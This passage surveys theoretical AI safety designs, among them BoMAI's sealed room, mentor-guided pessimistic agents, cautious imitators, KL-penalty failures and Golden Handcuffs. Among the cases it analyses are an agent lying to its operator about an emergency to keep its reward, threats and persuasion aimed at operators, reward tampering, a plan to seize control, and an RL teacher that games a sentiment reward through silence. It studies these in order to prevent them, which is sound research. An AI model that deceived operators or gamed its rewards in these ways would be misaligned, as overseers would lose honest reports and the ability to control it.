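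*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The steady button always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain button gives nothing until some unknown step, and 1 per press from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50 per cent probability to the uncertain button never giving a reward and 25 per cent to it giving one from the start, and it spreads the other 25 per cent over later steps. Its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the uncertain button at the start is worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than the steady 0.5, so the agent should explore early.

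Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain button at step 100 and gets no reward. It is then 99 per cent sure that the button will never give one, so another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent learns nothing from pressing the steady button, so its beliefs don't change and it never tries the uncertain one again. If the uncertain button starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent will still get 0.5 forever when it could have had 1.

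By the same arithmetic, a failure at step 9 or later is enough to end the agent's exploration for good. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, may explore for longer, but a failure at step 99 or later stops it too. Cohen and colleagues think giving up is reasonable for AIXI, given the alternative.

### When an agent has to try everything

The alternative is to build in extra exploration. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If its planning horizon is bounded, Inq meets the strong standard with probability 1 in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic agent could do this with a computable discount function, but their proof doesn't apply to Inq because it sometimes acts at random.

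Traps make this success less reassuring. A trap is a situation from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects. Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. If the agent is in a trap where every action gives reward 0, the best policy also gets 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps.

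Cohen and colleagues prove that falling into traps is more than a risk for asymptotically optimal agents. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tried some sequence of actions only 100 times in its whole life, although it kept getting opportunities to try it again. Some computable environment is identical to the true one, except that the 101st try brings the maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same things and behave the same way in both environments, so in the second it would miss that reward forever. That contradicts strong asymptotic optimality, so the agent can't stop at 100 tries or at any other number.

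The argument needs one assumption, that the agent never gets permanently close to the maximum reward in the true environment. An agent that already had the maximum would have nothing better to look for. Under this assumption, the agent must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as opportunities for it keep arising.

Some of those courses of action are ruinous. If one of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. By the theorem, with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually has no recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent with no such opportunity "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself.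 For agents that meet only the weak standard, they prove the same result about opportunities that come up regularly.

The word "incapacitated" may be too strong. An agent whose operators had blocked its access to every danger would fit the definition, even if it worked perfectly well. The theorem also sets no time limit, so the destruction could come after any realistic lifetime. The agent has to try everything only because it must do well even in bizarre environments, such as one where repeating an action for the 101st time brings a huge reward. If a designer could rule out such environments, the agent would not need to explore so much, but ruling them out takes knowledge that a universal agent doesn't start with.

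One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He thought it very unlikely and never tried it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. AIXI could also decide against jumping, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to jump.

Much reinforcement learning research avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues object that this is riskier than most simplifying assumptions. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of noise often does only slightly worse in practice, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically.

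### Two unlabelled buttons

An agent finds two buttons, one on the left and one on the right. Pressing one gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while the other is a trap that gives 0 forever. Until it presses one, the agent gets a reward of 0.3 per step and observes nothing that indicates which button is the trap.

There are two possible worlds, one where the left button is the trap and one where the right button is. The agent's experience is the same in both until it presses a button, so it chooses which to press first with the same probabilities in both. If it always ends up pressing a button and starts with the left one 70 per cent of the time, it has a 70 per cent chance of ruin in the first world and 30 per cent in the second. Whatever probabilities it uses, its chance of ruin is at least 50 per cent in one of the worlds. It can stay safe by pressing neither button, but then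 it earns 0.3 when it could have had 1, and this gap never closes. More intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which button is the trap until it presses one.

A prior can break the tie. If AIXI starts out 99 per cent sure that the left button is safe, it will press that button. But this figure comes from whoever chose the machine $U$, and nothing in AIXI's experience supports it. The designer has in effect labelled the buttons, and if the labels are wrong, AIXI will press the dangerous button while almost certain that it is safe.

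Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, conclude that an agent in an unrestricted environment can't guarantee safety without outside guidance. One source of guidance is a trusted mentor who explores in the agent's place. In the two-button example, a mentor who knows which button is the trap needs to convey only one bit. A mentor who doesn't know can keep the agent safe only by leaving both buttons alone and settling for 0.3.

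## Does isolation with short-term goals keep it harmless?

A mentor can keep an agent out of traps, but an agent that survives and comes to understand the world may still find that seizing control of the world would earn it the most reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a variant of AIXI that has no incentive to seek power in the outside world. They call it BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), where "myopic" means it plans only for the near future. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far too much computation to run.

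### A room with one door

BoMAI runs in episodes, each with the same number of steps. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

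BoMAI maximises its total reward in the current episode and ignores all later ones. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the reward it is maximising. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with a maximum reward of 1 each, and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 12 in all. A plan that would secure full reward in all later episodes, but requires the operator to leave after five steps, earns at most 5 in the current episode, so BoMAI keeps working. A far-sighted agent might take the plan because it would also count the later rewards.

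Cohen and colleagues include a human operator so that BoMAI can do tasks that no program can grade, such as proposing a research agenda. The operator is not meant to act as a guard.

### Catching up with the mentor

BoMAI plans with the single most probable model of its world instead of AIXI's weighted mixture. To learn, it sometimes hands a whole episode over to a human mentor, who chooses the actions. The probability of this is

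$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot\text{IG}\}$$

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from such an episode, about both the world and the mentor's policy, and $\eta$ is a positive constant.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum over BoMAI's lifetime. If the mentor controls an episode with probability $p$, then by BoMAI's own estimate the episode yields on average at least $p$ times IG in information, which is at least $p^2/\eta$. The sum is finite because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only finite information to gain. The mentor may still have to step in forever, but less and less often. If the probability in episode $i$ were $i^{-0.6}$, which the theorem allows, the mentor would control about 630 of the first million episodes.

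As exploration fades, BoMAI's predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's. It picks the policy with the highest predicted reward, so in the long run it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues expect, but don't prove, that it will do far better than people, because people learn only part of what they could from their observations.

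The theorem doesn't help much in estimating how long BoMAI needs its mentor. The bound on the sum of squares is inversely proportional to the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. If each weight were $2^{-100}$, together they would multiply the bound by about $10^{60}$.

### Penalising memory

In this room, power outside is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI has to learn that. As with the box and the camera, its experience fits both a distal model, in which the reward is the number the operator types, and a proximal model, in which the reward is the number the computer ends up storing. Events after the episode might change the stored number, so if BoMAI planned with the proximal model, it would have a reason to influence events outside the room.

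Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on any outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause. To favour benign models, they use a prior that penalises memory. Each model is a program with two phases. During an episode, it reads BoMAI's actions and prints observations and rewards, using only $\ell$ cells of working memory. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't print. The model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1 and a smaller $\beta$ means a harsher penalty.

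A benign model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and compute what happened there afterwards, when memory use isn't limited. A model in which the episode's reward depends on what the operator does after leaving has to simulate those events before it can output the reward, so it must fit them into the limited memory along with the room. If this takes ten extra cells, the benign model starts with 1,024 times as much weight at $\beta=0.5$, and ten billion times as much at $\beta=0.1$, other things being equal. Experience doesn't change this ratio while both models predict equally well.

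The safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model. Under this *Space Requirements Assumption*, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The proof compares the true model with all the models that need more memory. If the true model starts with more than 100 times their combined weight, the chance that BoMAI keeps returning to one of them forever is below 1 per cent. In the long run, the model BoMAI chooses becomes accurate, and by the assumption, an accurate model that needs no more memory than the true one must be benign.

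No fixed $\beta$ gives certainty, and a harsh penalty slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 100 more cells than a crude one but assigns twice as much probability to what happens in each episode. The accurate model overtakes the crude one after about 100 episodes at $\beta=0.5$, 330 at $\beta=0.1$ and 1,000 at $\beta=0.001$. An accurate model of a room with a person in it would presumably need far more than 100 extra cells.

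*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) refines the prior to count a program's internal states as well as its memory cells. Doubling the number of states carries the same penalty as adding one cell, since either lets the program keep track of one more bit.

### Do harmful models really need more memory?

Cohen and colleagues tested a looser claim, that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They used a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning agents for OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. For each of ten environments, they took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and measured its memory by the width of its widest layer. The width was 20 or less in the two smallest environments, whose states have two and three dimensions. In the two largest, with 24 dimensions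 each, it was 400 and 1,600.

This is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim to settle the matter. The two largest environments have the same number of dimensions, yet one needed a network four times as wide. These networks also mainly choose actions and don't have to predict the whole environment. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but Cohen and colleagues found no such data.

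The assumption seems reasonable for a program that simulates the room and the outside world separately. It is harder to judge for stranger programs, such as those in which a simulated civilisation manipulates the predictions. The memory penalty does not apply to what a program simulates between episodes, so a civilisation could exist then and prepare predictions for the next episode. The assumption has to cover such programs too, and the leaderboard provides no evidence about them.

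### Before the guarantee takes effect

The theorem doesn't establish when BoMAI will settle on benign models, and Cohen and colleagues offer only "informal claims" about the period before then. They expect BoMAI to learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. It never observes the outside world directly, so it should learn about the door long before it can make elaborate plans for the world outside. That order of learning is plausible, but a single bad episode could cause a disaster.

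*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019) invited criticism of the design and offered prizes for the best comments. One critic argued that the safety theorem didn't need the special machinery against tampering models. Whenever BoMAI acted on a model's false prediction that tampering would increase its reward, the result would count against that model, so BoMAI could make only finitely many attempts. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime. They were discussing an earlier version of BoMAI, whose prior penalised computing time. The criticism matters for the later version too, because a guarantee about the limit allows many failed attempts to seize power, or one that succeeds and prevents any further episodes.

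The memory penalty offers some protection from the start. The inequality behind the 1 per cent figure also limits the chance that a model needing more memory than the true one will ever rank highest. The remaining danger comes from inaccurate models that need less memory. Cohen similarly said of the earlier version that, for much of the time before the limit, the agent would have to be confused to be dangerous. A confused agent seems less likely to carry out a complicated plan, but nobody has proved that its mistakes would be harmless.

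### What the operator takes out of the room

BoMAI has no incentive to seek or avoid any particular effect on the outside world. Its answers still have effects there, because the operator remembers them and may act on them. BoMAI also earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not the answer is correct.

In Wei Dai's medical example, an operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI will answer no, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end its rewards. One suggestion in the discussion was to let the operator enter a single total reward for the episode at any time, so that BoMAI would have less reason to keep the operator in the room.

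Dai's larger worry was that an operator might leave the room convinced of a bad but extremely persuasive idea and spread it, even though BoMAI gained nothing from its spread. Cohen thought this was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since BoMAI wouldn't be trying to cause one, and suggested adjusting the setup after any failure. Dai replied that repeated adjustments would also raise the chance that BoMAI eventually hit on a catastrophic form of persuasion. The theorem can't resolve this disagreement because it covers only what BoMAI has an incentive to do, and the harm Dai describes is a side effect.

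BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a serious concern but not extremely dangerous. BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent it from carrying out the threat by doing nothing after leaving.

They suggest repeated questioning to deal with answers that are convincing but wrong. The operators ask for a proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next, and become better judges as they go. Dai pointed out that the second answer is also designed to convince, so the operators would need an argument against that one too, and so on. If they had to check three replies to each answer for five levels, the last level alone would have 243 replies.

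The 2021 paper describes two variants that might give better answers. In one, two agents debate a question in the same room, and both lose if the door opens early. In the other, the agent tries to improve the operator's forecasts. After the conversation, the operator states a probability for some event, and the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. If the event happens, raising the operator's estimate from 50 to 90 per cent improves the score from −0.69 to −0.11. This agent predicts the recorded outcomes as if its actions couldn't affect them, so it has no reason to rig the record.

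### The price of a short horizon

The original BoMAI can work only on tasks that the operator can judge without leaving the room. One commenter imagined asking it whether to build wind farms. If the farms later killed birds and pests multiplied, BoMAI would lose no reward for its bad advice. Cohen suggested that a cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside the room and come back better informed. The researcher would then be responsible for the long-term plan, since BoMAI would have no incentive to make the next episode go better.

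Paul Christiano argued that a system whose answers only look good would leave its users far behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Longer episodes would allow more ambitious tasks but also give BoMAI more time to influence the operator.

Two of BoMAI's three designers later had doubts about short horizons in general. In their 2022 paper on why advanced agents would intervene in the provision of reward, Cohen and colleagues list myopia as one of the approaches they have concerns about.

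BoMAI is short-sighted by definition, but a neural network might not be. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which rewards only short-term results, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself considers only the short term. Myopic training may not produce myopic cognition. The article also argues that there are several ways a time limit can fail to prevent deception, even though deception often means giving up reward now to get more later.

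Short-sighted agents might even cooperate across time. *Non-myopia stories* describes a series of stamp collectors, each of whom cares only about today's stamps. Each might still work to produce stamps for tomorrow, reasoning that yesterday's collector thought the same way and so produced more for today. Myopic training would usually discourage this because it reduces short-term reward. BoMAI wouldn't reason like this, since it assumes that its policy affects the world only through its own actions.

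Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep a short horizon without giving up long-term tasks. Like the apple-picking agents that Uesato and colleagues trained on ratings, their agent maximises only its next rating from a supervisor who takes long-term consequences into account. If the agent uses one step to set up a trick, it gets no credit for any reward the trick brings later. In three experimental settings, including two-step tasks for language models, the method prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning caused, without anyone having to detect it. The method does not protect against tricks that need only one step, and the agent will learn a long plan only if the supervisor can see the value of each step.

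## Can a trusted mentor keep it within safe behaviour?

BoMAI has no reason to seek power because it ignores everything after the current episode, but this leaves the long-term planning to its operators. Michael Cohen and several co-authors have also designed agents that plan ahead and rely on a mentor for safety. The mentor only has to avoid causing disasters when it acts, and doesn't have to recognise them or describe them in advance.

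### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a pessimistic relative of AIXI. It ranks its world models by their current probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fixed share $\beta$ of its belief. It then judges each policy by the lowest value that any model in this set $\mathcal M^\beta$ predicts for it, and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest:

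$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$$

In the earlier example of two unlabelled buttons, one gives a reward of 1 forever, the other gives 0 forever, and waiting earns 0.3 per step. If AIXI thinks either button is equally likely to be the trap, it values pressing either one at 0.5, so it presses one. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent must include both possible worlds in its worst-case calculation. Each button then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent waits.

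Such an agent would learn little on its own, so it needs a rule for when to ask its mentor. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin between 0 and 2, the agent lets the mentor choose the next action. For example, if it draws a mentor who knows the safe button, the mentor's reward is 1 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.3, so it asks with a probability of 35 per cent. It also asks whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of 0.

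Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's policy, and that the true reward stays above some positive minimum. The proof does not show how long this takes.

The safety theorem shows that, for any event $E$ that has never happened, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it approaches zero as $\beta$ approaches 1. The proof uses a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until $E$ happens, this model predicts everything as well as the true one does, so no evidence counts against it. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent's set of models includes it, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then either chooses another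 action or asks its mentor.

A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI in a bad routine by making it expect ruin if it deviates. Cohen and Hutter use the same kind of expectation to keep their agent away from anything new, but the mentor can show it better routines.

The designer doesn't have to specify $E$, because the theorem covers every event that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory, including disasters people would recognise only much later. But the guarantee can require extreme pessimism. The chance of failure is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the prior weight of the copy. If that weight is $2^{-120}$, keeping the chance below 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be less than $10^{-38}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model gains weight and the copy gains with it. If the true model reached half of the agent's belief and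 the copy were 20 bits longer, $1-\beta$ could be about 5 in a billion for the same 1 per cent limit.

A pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. Suppose a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter ask how often people miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what they have observed, to judge how far a 99 per cent pessimistic agent might surpass a human mentor. They hesitantly answer "very often". However, the agent in the last example would need to be about 99.9999995 per cent pessimistic, and people probably miss far fewer patterns that are that certain.

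Pessimism may also discourage reward tampering. An ordinary agent might hold a piece of paper in front of the camera to test whether its reward is whatever the camera sees. A pessimistic agent that takes both possibilities seriously values this action at the lower of the two rewards they predict, so the test looks pointless. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and add that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones.

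### Copying the mentor, and asking when unsure

The coin example also shows a gap in the guarantee, since the pessimistic agent can make an event likely that would have been unlikely under its mentor. If the mentor made every choice, an observer would be unlikely ever to become 99 per cent sure that the coin was biased, but with the agent making choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually.

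In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop reward and have the agent only imitate the mentor. Earlier proofs about imitation covered tasks that restart, such as driving where the learner gets a new car after every crash, but this agent gets no restarts.

The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the mentor. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a 70 per cent chance of turning left and 30 per cent of turning right, while another gives 40 and 60. The imitator turns left 40 per cent of the time, turns right 30 per cent, and asks the mentor the remaining 30 per cent. If a third plausible model ruled out turning right, the imitator would turn right only when it asked the mentor and the mentor chose to.

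A model counts as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a parameter. If the mentor's true policy has prior weight $w$, the chance that it ever drops out of the plausible set is at most $\alpha/w$, or 1 per cent when $\alpha = w/100$. While the true policy stays in the set, the imitator is no more likely to take any given action on its own than the mentor is to take it.

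The imitator may never stop asking, but it asks less and less often. With $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions and $\theta_t$ as the probability of asking at step $t$,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^3\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the design with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator has about half a million models of her. A client leaves once convinced that the recommendations don't follow the right pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4 per cent of recommendations, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$, so the imitator performed far better than the proof guarantees.

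In one of these runs, after 1,000 steps, the plausible models assigned a particular request for the second client probabilities ranging from 11 to 44 per cent. The imitator cautiously used the lowest of these, 11 per cent, although the travel agent's true probability was 22 per cent.

Another theorem limits how much more likely an event can become when the imitator replaces the mentor. This bound is very weak. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/2, $\alpha = 0.005$ and 1,000 steps, it is informative only for events whose probability under the mentor is below about $10^{-43{,}000}$. In practice it protects against little beyond things the mentor would never do.

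Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the imitator must have the mentor's true policy among its models, which is often unrealistic for a human mentor. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. If $\alpha$ shrinks along with $w$, the bound on asking grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, so each extra bit needed to describe the mentor's policy raises the bound sixteenfold.

### When staying close to an imitator is not enough

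An imitator has no goal beyond acting like its mentor. To get more from it, a developer can train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Companies train language models this way. The penalty limits optimisation, which, as we saw earlier, can help when the reward is flawed. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how the penalty can fail when the original imitator is only a learned model of a trusted person.

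The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy from the original one, taken over whole sequences of actions. Cohen and colleagues measure it in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each. If the new policy is certain to do something that the original did with probability $p$, the penalty is $\ln(1/p)$. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows behaviour that had a 1 in 22,000 chance under the original policy, and a limit of 20 nats allows behaviour that had a 1 in 485 million chance. If the original policy gave the behaviour no chance, the penalty is infinite.

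Suppose a trusted engineer would never delete the company's backups. In a situation it has never seen, the imitator can't rule out deletion, so it assigns it a probability of one in a million. An agent that is certain to delete the backups then has an infinite KL divergence from the engineer, but only 13.8 nats from the imitator. Training ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to the engineer's actions, but not that it rules out everything the engineer would never do.

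Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal Bayesian imitator with the universal prior. Any program that models the engineer can be altered by adding an instruction to switch, once some unprecedented event $E$ happens, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Until $E$ happens, the altered program makes the same predictions as the original, so both fit the training data equally well. If the instruction adds $\Delta$ bits, the altered programs have about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the originals. An agent that waits for $E$ and then switches therefore diverges from the imitator by roughly $\Delta$ bits in total, however long it continues afterwards.

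The instruction is short if both the event and the goal are simple, and "add up the rewards" is a very simple goal. But the instruction must also contain a number that depends on the target reward and on the probability of the history so far, and the theorem is worrying only if that number is short. Cohen and colleagues note that a suitable target may make the number simpler, but they admit that its length is harder to understand.

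More training data hardly helps. As the imitator sees more of the world, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the switch needs a more complex trigger. But the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers of self-driving cars face a similar problem, since unprecedented road conditions keep turning up even with enormous data sets.

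Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting the KL divergence, even with a perfect copy of the trusted person. Under that limit, the agent would raise the probability only of actions that are best for the flawed reward.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. In a written conversation, an agent plays a teacher and the unmodified Mixtral plays a student. After each student reply, a second model scores how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as its reward. The agent starts out as Mixtral and has a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

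With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. The agent used most of the nats at the start, because once both sides had been silent for a few turns, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence. The agent also used some to switch from double to single spacing, which fits more empty replies into the same length. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough to change the spacing and achieved silence only part of the time.

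GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher "better" | Less optimised teacher more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Making the conversation longer without raising the total budget didn't make the teacher behave more naturally. Empty messages stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Developers often think of the penalty per token, which falls as the conversation gets longer, but Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total instead.

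They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved more than 10 nats from real human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. It supports the claim that an agent can adopt a simple, unnatural habit with a one-time increase in KL divergence, then keep it with little further increase. It doesn't establish that seizing control of a reward signal would be simple in the same sense, because silence was simple for reasons specific to silence. The only harm in the experiment was that the teacher was rude.

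### Measuring distance from a cautious imitator

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues replace the ordinary imitator with the cautious one that asks for help. As long as the mentor's true policy stays among its plausible models, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor does. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so an agent within 20 nats of the imitator is also within 20 nats of the mentor. If the mentor would never delete the backups, an agent held to any finite limit on divergence would never delete them either.

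Sometimes the plausible models disagree so much that every action carries too large a penalty, so the agent must be able to refuse to act and ask for help. The paper summarises the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models. One idea is to train several imitators and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the imitators might miss the same possibility. They also accept that an agent that must stay close to human behaviour will gain less from superhuman intelligence, but they hope for "decently-superhuman" performance.

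### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen return to an agent that maximises expected reward at almost every step, and make it cautious by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from a new scheme and possibly a great deal to lose. It is like an employee with golden handcuffs, who is paid too well to risk leaving.

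A designer could get the same effect by squeezing the true rewards into the top of the range. If the agent believes rewards can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 but only receives rewards between 0.999 and 1, this is equivalent to $L = 999$.

The agent, which we can call the optimiser when it acts for itself, gives way to a mentor in two situations:

- If the highest value it can expect from any policy is −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step.
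- At random times, a mentor takes over for a longer period so that the agent can learn from it.

There may be several mentors. A random handover starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The handovers become rarer but also longer, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the mentors stay in charge for a large share of the time until very late:

| Step | Chance of starting a handover | Length in steps | Share of time under a mentor |
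|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |

The regret theorem compares the agent with the best of its mentors, leaving out any that it picks too rarely. Let $V^{\text{best}}_t$ be the value of following that mentor from step $t$ and $V^{\text{GH}}_t$ the value of the agent's own policy. Then, for some constant $c$ and all large enough $T$,

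$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;V^{\text{best}}_t-V^{\text{GH}}_t\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;c\,T^{2/3}\ln T$$

The total shortfall grows more slowly than $T$, so the average shortfall per step goes to zero. For any small $\varepsilon$, once $T$ is large enough, the agent falls short by $\varepsilon$ or more on fewer than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ of the first $T$ steps. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has only one mentor and no such rate.

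### Novelty as a short stopping rule

To state their safety theorem, Ebtekar and Cohen need a measure of how new a situation is. They use *stopping complexity*, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in 2017 and Andreev and colleagues in 2018. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at that moment.

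The rule "halt the first time the robot opens the fuse box" is short, so the moment it picks out counts as novel. An ordinary moment may have no shorter description than its step number, which takes about 30 bits if the number is around a billion. Early in the agent's life, even step numbers are short, so every moment counts as novel and the mentors choose most of the actions.

A related quantity, the *stopping probability* $M_{\text{stop}}$, is the chance that a random program halts at exactly that moment. The stopping probabilities of all the moments in a history add up to at most 1. Therefore, at most 1,000 moments can have a stopping probability of 0.001 or higher, so truly novel moments must be rare.

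The safety theorem states that, for some constant $c$, the optimiser never acts after a history $h$ if

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h)\;\ge\;\frac{c}{L+1}$$

When it does act, it never takes an action that would lead to a moment with a stopping probability this high.

The proof again uses worlds that turn bad when something new happens. Each world combines a program that correctly predicts everything so far with a second program that halts at the present moment. The world follows the first program until the second one halts, then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. The universal prior includes every such world, and all of them are consistent with the history. Together they make up a share $s$ of the agent's belief, and $s$ is at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability.

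In these bad worlds, the agent's value is $-L$, and in all others it is at most 1. Its expected value is therefore at most

$$(1-s)\cdot 1 - s\cdot L \;=\; 1-(L+1)\,s$$

which is −1 or less once $s$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 1{,}999$, it is enough for the bad worlds to hold one-thousandth of the agent's belief. The same calculation applies to the moment just after an action. If the optimiser is in control, its best action must have a value above −1, so that action can't lead to a moment this novel.

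For a particular event $E$, let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can tell whether $E$ has just happened. If

$$L\;\ge\;2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the optimiser will never cause $E$ before a mentor has done so. This would cover the first time a robot rewires its own reward receiver, for example, if its mentors never do that and $L$ is large enough. With an $L$ 1,000 times larger than necessary, the optimiser would leave at least the first 36 occurrences to the mentors.

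This guarantee is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's because it holds with certainty instead of high probability and doesn't depend on the true environment's prior weight.

### The price of a large L

Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the $L$ required to rule it out, and a larger $L$ means more work for the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the agent's value is −1 or less is at most

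$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. Suppose $K(E)+C$ is 20, the discount factor is 0.99 and $w_\mu$ is $2^{-100}$. Then $L$ is about a million, and the bound is 1,048,576 × 100 × 69.3, or about 7 billion steps. At one step per second, that would be 230 years. These safety handovers come on top of the random ones.

This is only an upper limit, so the true number could be far smaller. But 20 bits, less than three characters of text, is optimistic for encoding both the constant $C$ and a program that recognises a catastrophe in the agent's raw observations. At 100 bits, the limit would rise to about $9\times10^{33}$ steps. The true environment's complexity matters much less, because one more bit of it raises the limit by only 1 per cent.

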